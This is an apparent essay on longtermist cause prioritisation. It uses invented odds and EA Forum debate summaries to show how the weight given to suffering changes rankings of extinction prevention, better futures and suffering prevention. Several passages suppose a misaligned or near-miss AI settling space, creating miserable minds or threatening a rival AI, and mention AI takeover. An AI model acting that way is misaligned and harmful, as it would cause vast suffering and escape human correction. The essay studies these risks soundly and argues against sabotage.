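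If there is a one-in-five chance that a successor just like humanity would follow extinction, the stakes of preventing extinction fall by a fifth, but whether preventing it is good or bad doesn't change. For someone with a very high R, only the suffering matters, so extinction is the worse outcome if the successor is more than five times as likely as humanity to produce the bad future. More generally, DiGiovanni says that if the chance of a successor is p, its expansion has to be more than 1/p times as bad as ours for extinction to be worse. He doesn't think the evidence supports such a large difference. A new species on Earth would also need millions of years to develop, and aliens perhaps billions, so they could reach less of the universe than humans could.

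The calculation changes if AI causes the extinction, because the AI may be almost certain to spread through space. Suppose it definitely does, creates nothing good, and has a 4% chance of producing the bad future. Preventing this is worth 0.545 − 0.01R, so it is worthwhile only if R is below 54.5. If the chance is 6%, prevention is worthwhile at any R. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly every moral view would prefer expansion guided by human values. DiGiovanni very tentatively suggests that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans. For someone with an extremely high R, a small and highly speculative difference between AI and human expansion can therefore determine whether prevention is worthwhile.

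If the lives of wild animals are mostly bad, humanity may already be reducing suffering by destroying habitats, and it might one day help the animals that remain. But humans could also take wildlife to other planets or simulate it. DiGiovanni supposes a one-in-a-million chance that they do this on the scale of a million Earths. In expectation, that would add one Earth's worth of wild animal suffering, as much as humanity could remove by ending all of it here.

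There may also be suffering elsewhere that only a surviving civilisation could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make what they call wild guesses about this, taking the viewpoint of someone who cares only about suffering. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings or things that matter morally, and that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on relieving what is bad. The expected share spent on relief is therefore about 5% of all resources spent for or against our values. At a ratio of 40 to 1, the share spent on creating new suffering is 2.5%, so survival would prevent twice as much suffering as it causes.

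At DiGiovanni's ratio of 10 to 1, the relief falls to 4.5% and the new suffering rises to 10%. The two are equal at 21 to 1. Nobody can tell whether the true ratio is above or below 21 to 1, so this calculation cannot settle the question.

### Can our descendants decide?

Extinction is permanent, so someone who is unsure about the future might want humanity to survive and decide later, when people know more, whether to settle space. The benefit of keeping that choice open is called option value.

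Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option of deciding later not to settle space has positive but small value. To use it, future people would have to understand what settlement would be like, care about the right things, be willing to give up the economic benefits, and stop every group that wanted to go anyway. People who could do all this would probably settle space fairly well if they chose to. The worst futures are likely to be controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the option.

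They illustrate this with invented values for settling space, where each of the four cases is equally likely.

| Correct moral view | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing bad things matters most | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide not to settle |
| Creating good things matters too | −5 | 100 |

The option raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25, but it does not change the −100 outcome. In a separate model, where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the estimated option value is 0.07.

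The option is worth more to someone whose doubts are mainly about ethics and who trusts future people to resolve them, but nothing to someone who mainly fears that future agents won't care. Anthis calls the argument circular because it assumes that humanity will use its options well, which is what pessimists doubt. He adds that survival can also close off options, since it may be impossible to recall self-copying probes once they are spreading through the galaxy. Rozendal's thesis has a section titled *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*.

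### Is the sign unknowable?

A more sceptical response is that nobody can say anything useful about the value of a future so far away. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) points out that expert political forecasts fall to roughly chance accuracy within about five years, while estimates of the value of survival assume that lives will remain good for 100 million years or more. In the strong form of this view, we are completely ignorant, and for every possible utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero.

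Preventing extinction would still save the people alive now. For the $250 billion biosecurity programme discussed earlier, the paper reduces the years of life at stake from 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹¹ (50 years for each of 8 billion people). The programme then does worse than the best global health charities on nearly all the estimates.

In the weak form, we know a little about the distant future, which can be enough to favour the programme. If the chance that the future is good rises from 50% to 50.1%, the programme overtakes those charities on most estimates, because there are so many future lives.

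Both results depend on R being 1. If a utopia and a dystopia are equally likely, the expected value is (1 − R)/2, which is zero only if the dystopia is as bad as the utopia is good. At R = 10 it is −4.5. Someone who has no idea which future will happen can therefore still have a firm view about whether the gamble is worth taking.

The forecasting evidence also weakens the argument from intention less than it weakens predictions of particular events. You can expect a stranger's house to be warmer than the street in winter without knowing how they heat it, because people generally arrange things to suit themselves. But this reasoning applies much less to animals or digital minds in someone else's power than to the people doing the arranging. Whoever is alive in a million years may also want something quite different from what people want now.

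Someone might also refuse to choose 50% or any other precise figure, because every choice seems arbitrary. Suppose they will say only that the chance of the utopia is between 30% and 70%, and that the dystopia happens otherwise. At R = 1, the value of survival lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so its sign is unknown. At R = 0.1 it is always positive, from 0.23 to 0.67, and at R = 10 it is always negative, from −6.7 to −2.3.

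## How does the choice of ratio change which causes come first?

Suppose a donor can fund only one of three equally expensive projects. The projects' effects are invented, and so are the odds, which are the same as in the first section. There is a 10% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, there is a 50% chance of the good future, a 45% chance of a flawed one worth 0.1 and a 5% chance of a suffering-filled one worth −R.

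- Project A cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Survival is worth 0.545 − 0.05R, so A is worth 0.001 × (0.545 − 0.05R).
- Project B takes the odds given survival and moves 0.1 points from the flawed future to the good one, a gain of 0.9. Humanity survives 90% of the time, so B is worth 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.00081 whatever R is.
- Project C moves 0.02 points from the suffering-filled future to the flawed one, a gain of R + 0.1. It is worth 0.9 × 0.0002 × (R + 0.1), or 0.00018 × (R + 0.1).

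The table gives the results in millionths of the good future's value.

| R | A: prevent extinction | B: improve flawed futures | C: prevent suffering-filled futures | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 495 | 810 | 198 | B, A, C |
| 5 | 295 | 810 | 918 | C, B, A |
| 10 | 45 | 810 | 1,818 | C, B, A |
| 100 | −4,455 | 810 | 18,018 | C, B (A does harm) |

C overtakes A at an R of about 2.3 and B at 4.4, and A becomes harmful above 10.9. Someone with an R of 5 still thinks preventing extinction does good, but would fund it last.

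B beats A at every R only because of the effects chosen. If A cut the risk by 0.2 points instead, A would come first for R below 2.8, B for R between 2.8 and 4.4, and C for R above 4.4.

The thresholds also depend on the 5% chance of a suffering-filled future and on how project C's effect varies with that chance. C might always lower the chance by 0.02 percentage points, or it might always remove the same share of it (0.02 out of 5, or 1/250). In the next table, any change in this chance is offset by an opposite change in the chance of the flawed future.

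| Chance of a suffering-filled future | Points moved by C | C overtakes A | C overtakes B | A becomes harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 54.9 |
| 1% | 0.004 | 11.9 | 22.4 | 54.9 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 10.9 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.4 |

At a 1% chance, someone with an R of 10 would rank C first if C changes that chance by a fixed number of percentage points, and last if it removes a fixed share of the risk. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the choice between them affects the ranking as much as a large change in R would.

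In *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, OscarD (2024) draws three probability curves for the value of the future. If very bad futures are fairly likely, preventing them comes first. If they are very unlikely but good futures differ enormously in value, making good futures better comes first. If near-term extinction and a moderately good future are both likely, and very bad and very good futures are almost impossible, preventing extinction comes first. OscarD suspects that people choose between these curves mostly by intuition, and that arguments may not change their minds.

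In the comments, Vasco Grilo questions whether preventing extinction gives humanity a normal chance at an astronomically good future, since the probability taken from extinction might move mostly to futures only slightly better than dying out soon. OscarD replies that it should be spread evenly over all the other futures unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. If half the worlds saved by project A died out shortly afterwards anyway, every figure in A's column would halve, but A would still become harmful at a ratio of 10.9.

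### Priorities on a downside-focused view

Some researchers call a moral view downside-focused if, given what they know about the world, it mostly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. With the invented odds and effects, anyone with an R above 4.4 has a downside-focused view. A classical utilitarian who is pessimistic enough about the future also has one.

People with downside-focused views can hope for a paradise without thinking that creating one is the best thing to work on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the future goes on much like the present, with all its suffering confined to Earth, and a 10% chance that it spreads a billion planets' worth of suffering through space. Replacing the first possibility entirely with a paradise would prevent 0.1 planets' worth of suffering in expectation, while cutting the chance of the second by one percentage point would prevent 10 million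 planets' worth.

Preventing extinction looks unpromising on these views, because without humanity or a successor nobody would spread suffering through space. But work against nuclear war and pandemics mostly prevents catastrophes that some people would survive. Suppose a civilisation that collapsed would have a 90% chance of recovering and settling space, and that ours would certainly settle it if it didn't collapse. If each would have a 5% chance of producing a suffering-filled future once it settled space, preventing the collapse would raise the overall chance of such a future from 4.5% to 5%. If the rebuilt civilisation's chance were 6%, perhaps because the survivors had harsher values or there was less trust between nations, preventing the collapse would lower the overall chance from 5.4% to 5%. Preventing it would make no difference if the rebuilt civilisation's chance were about 5.6%.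 Even someone who cares only about suffering therefore has to judge how a rebuilt civilisation would compare with ours before deciding whether this work does harm.

The case for AI alignment is different, because a misaligned AI might settle space itself. If it didn't care about suffering, it might create miserable minds whenever they were even slightly useful, as workers or in detailed simulations of evolution. An AI with compassionate goals would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid this.

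The danger is a near miss, in which an AI almost shares human values. Such an AI might try to fill the universe with happy minds but misunderstand what makes them happy, or faithfully carry out the wishes of people who hate some group. A rival AI could threaten it with what humans most want to avoid.

The value of an alignment project could depend heavily on how many near misses are filled with suffering, as an example with invented figures shows. Out of 10,000 possible futures, the project changes 100 that an indifferent AI would have controlled, making 90 of them good and 10 near misses. Without the project, 4 of the 100 would have been filled with suffering and the rest worth nothing. A good future counts as 1 and a suffering-filled one as −R. If half the near misses are suffering-filled, the number of such futures rises from 4 to 5 and the project is worth 90 − R, so it does harm if R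 is above 90. If only one of the ten is suffering-filled, the number falls from 4 to 1 and the project is worth 90 + 3R, which is positive whatever ratio is chosen.

Someone with a high R therefore has reason to care which kind of alignment work gets done. Designing AI systems that people can correct leaves time to notice a mistake. Developers could also give early systems modest aims, such as preventing an arms race, before anyone tries to build all of human values into a machine. People who mainly want a utopia have good reasons to support both approaches, so the disagreement about R matters less here than for pandemics.

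### Widening the moral circle

In 2018, Anthis tentatively favoured moral circle expansion over AI alignment because he thought the expected value of the far future was close to zero and few people were working to expand moral concern with the far future in mind.

Anthis also compared the range of outcomes each kind of work could affect. Widening moral concern might turn one of the worst futures into one of the best, a gain of 1 + R, while preventing extinction gains at most 1. If R is 1, the first range is twice as large as the second. Anthis dismissed this as a weak consideration because causes often differ by factors of ten or a thousand. If R is 10, the first range is 11 times as large. Anthis believes that a given amount of energy can produce a dystopia far worse than the best utopia is good, so his view implies that the factor should be well above two. He adds that misaligned AI might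 also produce terrible futures, which would give alignment work a similar range.

Anthis's comparison of how neglected the two causes are depends on what counts as work on moral circle expansion. In 2016, AI alignment received around $6.6 million. Animal Charity Evaluators and the charities it recommends most highly had combined budgets of about $7.5 million. But Anthis knew of only one organisation in the effective altruism community devoted explicitly to moral circle expansion for the sake of the far future, the Sentience Institute, which he co-founded. He expected moral circle expansion to remain more neglected because humans have a selfish interest in AI that does what they want, and much less of one in the welfare of strange digital minds.

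Anthis thought the best argument against his position was that technical research tends to be easier than changing society. A reply under *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* objects that wider moral concern would make the crucial difference on few routes to an AI dystopia. For instance, an AI that ignores its makers' values won't treat anyone better because its makers were kind. Anthis accepts that this is true of some outcomes, but points out that moral concern could still matter if AI never arrived, if it developed slowly enough for people to make it safe quite easily, or if it came from an institution with little interest in alignment. Alignment research would make less difference in those cases, so each kind of work can help in some cases where the other would help less.

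### Dickens changes his mind about animals

Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, writes that around 2015 he hesitated to fund AI safety because an AI aligned with humans might still be bad for animals. In 2024 he set this worry aside, expecting that other beings would probably be fine if people solved alignment. He returned to it in 2025, reasoning that even if an aligned AI has an 80% chance of being good for animals, it has a 20% chance of not being good for them, and work on that problem gets much less than 20% of the money that AI safety gets. If cost-effectiveness falls in proportion to the amount already spent, an extra dollar should do more good on that problem than on AI safety.

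The calculation leaves out how bad each outcome is. Dickens puts the chance that AI kills everyone at around 50%, so the chance of an aligned AI that is bad for animals is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If both outcomes are worth 0, the animal problem is a fifth the size of the extinction problem, which fits his 20% comparison. But if the future that is bad for animals is full of suffering, it is worth −R, where the good future is worth 1. The expected loss is then 0.1 × (1 + R), compared with 0.5 for extinction. At an R of 1, the animal problem is two-fifths the size of the extinction problem, and at an R of 10 it is more than twice the size. Someone who sets R high should therefore find his argument more convincing than he does.

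Dickens still gave his money to groups that campaign against existential risk from AI. He expects this work to do more good than work on AI and animals if the two have equal funding, and he thinks his favorite projects, such as talking to policymakers, may be even more neglected. He also wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone has shown it is safe. He calls the ban a bad plan, but less bad than the others. If it worked, it would also give people more time to protect animals.

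### When the bigger problem is harder to work on

MacAskill suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing s-risks, though he is far from certain. His reasons are that his weight of 4 to 10 for suffering is fairly modest, that he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and that s-risks are hard to reduce.

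On the invented odds, MacAskill's preference depends heavily on the third reason. Moving a percentage point of probability from the suffering-filled future to the flawed one gains R + 0.1, while moving a point from the flawed future to the good one gains 0.9. With an amount ratio of 1, MacAskill's weights give an R between 4 and 10, so the first change is worth 4.6 to 11 times as much as the second. His preference then makes sense if the first change is harder to make by more than that factor. It could easily be, especially if suffering-filled futures are already so unlikely that there is little probability left to move.

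MacAskill says many people who work on s-risks have concluded that they are "clueless" about how to reduce these risks, and refers to an announcement by the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation devoted to the problem. A participant in the *Discussion Thread* for the 2025 forum debate mentioned posts by current and former researchers at the Center that question whether anyone is well placed to improve the distant future.

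If project C is as likely to do harm as to do an equal amount of good, its expected value is zero at any R. If the odds are 55 to 45 in its favour, it keeps a tenth of its value and is worth more than B only if R is above about 45. Work to prevent extinction can backfire too, but it is usually easier to tell whether a vaccine stockpile makes a pandemic less deadly than whether a new idea about AI bargaining makes threats less likely in a thousand years.

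Mogensen raised a related worry in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion held during the debate. Extinction is permanent, but a change in values or institutions may fade unless something locks it in. If only a fifth of the effects of B and C last, A comes first up to an R of about 6.3, C comes first above that, and B never does. MacAskill answered that AI-enforced institutions, or the settlement of easily defended star systems, make lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely.

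MacAskill also argued that the neglect of work on better futures is a reason to favour it. The US government values a reduction in risk that prevents one expected death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all by 0.1 percentage points. He doesn't expect them to spend that much, but he thinks warnings will lead them to spend some of it, whereas hardly anyone would pay to have distant galaxies put to good use. In Tremlett's discussion, Tremlett and one other person doubted that a figure designed for small regulatory decisions could be scaled up like this.

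As for difficulty, MacAskill pointed out that a decade earlier he had been very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and that dozens of organisations now work on it. The example is encouraging, but that work grew partly because AI systems appeared that people could study, and nobody will be able to run experiments on a galactic civilisation before deciding how to influence it.

### The Existential Choices debate

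From 17 to 23 March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to increase the value of futures in which "we" survive. The debate statement, given in full in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, seems to set project A against projects B and C. The organisers published the result as an image in *Best of*, with no figure in the text, though a single figure would have been hard to interpret.

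One difficulty was the definition of "our", which covered all intelligent life originating on Earth. If an AI killed everyone and built a lasting civilisation, that would therefore count as survival. MacAskill noted that this puts most work on AI safety under improving the future. At least one voter ignored the definition and used the ordinary meaning of extinction. Tremlett considered changing the definition so that an AI world with no conscious or morally valuable minds would count as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that people with different ethical views would then disagree about which futures counted as extinction.

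The definition also affected estimates of the risk. Fin Moorhouse put the chance of total extinction this century well below 1%. MacAskill put the chance of passing the point of no return at 1 to 5%. Greg Colbourn put the risk at around 90% without a moratorium, because he expected AI to wipe out all life on Earth and didn't think the AI itself would matter morally. Someone who thinks the total risk is 0.5% can't expect many projects to cut it by 0.1 percentage points, so these people would disagree about project A even if they used the same R.

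Many voters gave reasons about difficulty rather than value. One thought that making good futures better was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. Another challenged people to name work from 20 years earlier that was done for the sake of the future and still mattered. Others gave reasons that bear on R. John Salter thought the far future looked bad on average, so reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm. Charlie Harrison worried that people might treat digital minds as they treat livestock.

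Michael St Jules is on the same side as Salter, but his argument doesn't require pessimism. He sees no value in ensuring, for their own sake, that future beings exist. On this view, preventing extinction helps only the billions of people who would otherwise die, whereas improving the future could help an astronomical number of beings who will exist if humanity survives. Like the Asymmetry, this view raises R without giving suffering extra weight within a life.

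### Projects that serve both aims

In *jackva's quick takes*, the user jackva complained that the debate had little practical use because few projects predictably help with only one of the two aims. Another contributor to the EA Forum's debate page thought projects aimed only at improving the future seemed to offer less leverage than ones that also make survival more likely. One voter who was 93% of the way towards disagreeing with the statement also supported PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of advanced AI.

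Suppose a fourth project costs as much as the others and combines half the effect of A with half the effect of C. Its value, in millionths of the good future, is 281.5 + 65R.

| R | Best single-purpose project | Mixed project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 (B) | 347 |
| 5 | 918 (C) | 607 |
| 10 | 1,818 (C) | 932 |
| 100 | 18,018 (C) | 6,782 |

The mixed project is never the best choice, but its value is positive at every R, so it is useful to a group that can't agree on a value of R. Its appeal depends on the invented effects. If it had the full effect of both A and C, as some AI policy work might, it would beat C at any R below 10.9 and B at any R above about 1.9.

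80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* gives examples of work that could improve the future if humanity survives. Researchers could try to build AI systems that reflect on ethics and want to act well. They could also study which AI systems are conscious, so that people consider those systems' interests when making momentous decisions. The first may also help prevent an AI takeover, while the second seems aimed mostly at the quality of the future.

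How far one kind of work can serve both aims depends partly on whether a world where AI goes well for humans will, by default, go well for other sentient beings. The forum chose this question for another debate in March 2026 (Tremlett, 2026, *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*). If the answer is yes, most of the work of protecting animals and digital minds is the same as the work of protecting people. If the answer is no, someone with a high R has to fund that protection separately.

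### Why not make extinction more likely?

At an R of 100, project A does harm, so a project that undid it would do good. In the debate thread, Colbourn asked Salter why, given his view, he didn't work to increase the risk of extinction. Salter answered that it would be hard to do so without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing people. St Jules added that someone who thinks work to prevent extinction does harm has the honest alternative of trying to persuade others to stop.

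These rules don't depend on R, because believing an outcome is better doesn't commit anyone to imposing it on others. People with a high R may also believe they owe something to the billions of others who want to go on living and have plans for their children. Someone who thinks only consequences matter can't appeal to such duties directly, but still has reasons to reject sabotage.

One reason not to sabotage project A is that it would probably be a poor use of money. To someone with an R of 100, undoing A is worth 4,455 millionths of the good future, while project C is worth 18,018. With these invented effects, C is more than 3.6 times as good as undoing A, however high R is. C is also worth 198 to someone with an R of 1, so they have no reason to fight over it. This shouldn't be the only argument against sabotage, though, because destroying things is often easier than protecting them. If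 causing a catastrophe were ten times as easy as preventing one, the comparison would favour sabotage, and the other reasons would have to rule it out.

Cooperation is a stronger reason. If one group spends a million dollars preventing extinction and another spends a million making it more likely, the money may achieve nothing, and each group will start guarding against the other. Both would do better if those who fear extinction took extra care to avoid near misses in AI alignment, and those who fear suffering didn't interfere with work to prevent extinction. This bargain requires trust, and others wouldn't trust a group known to want everyone dead.

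The same problem arises between people with identical values. Suppose two friends both have an R of 10, but one thinks there is a 4% chance of a suffering-filled future if humanity survives, and the other thinks it is 7%. With a 50% chance of the good future and flawed futures making up the rest, survival is worth about 0.15 to the first friend and about −0.16 to the second. If each acted on the sign of their own estimate, they would work against each other because of a three-percentage-point difference that neither can measure. Either might also change their mind after reading a better argument, but extinction could not be reversed.

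Doubt about ethics supports the same conclusion. The modeller from the section on moral uncertainty finds it most plausible that suffering and happiness deserve equal weight, and on that view making extinction more likely would be a disaster. Reducing the chance of a suffering-filled future is good on all her views, as is most work to improve flawed futures.

Cooperation also limits how people with a high R should try to spread their values. One participant in the *Discussion Thread* worried that some work on better futures is close to zero-sum, since capturing 5% more of the universe for utilitarian aims leaves 5% less for everyone else. Anthis thinks moral circle expansion mostly avoids this problem, because he has never heard anyone object that they want to keep their moral circle small. People hold on to their religion and their concern for their families much more firmly than to indifference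 towards other creatures. He may be underestimating how much people would object if concern for other creatures cost them money, as it would for anyone who owned a workforce of digital minds. But persuading those owners openly, or paying them to treat the minds well, would still leave them a future whose direction they could dispute.
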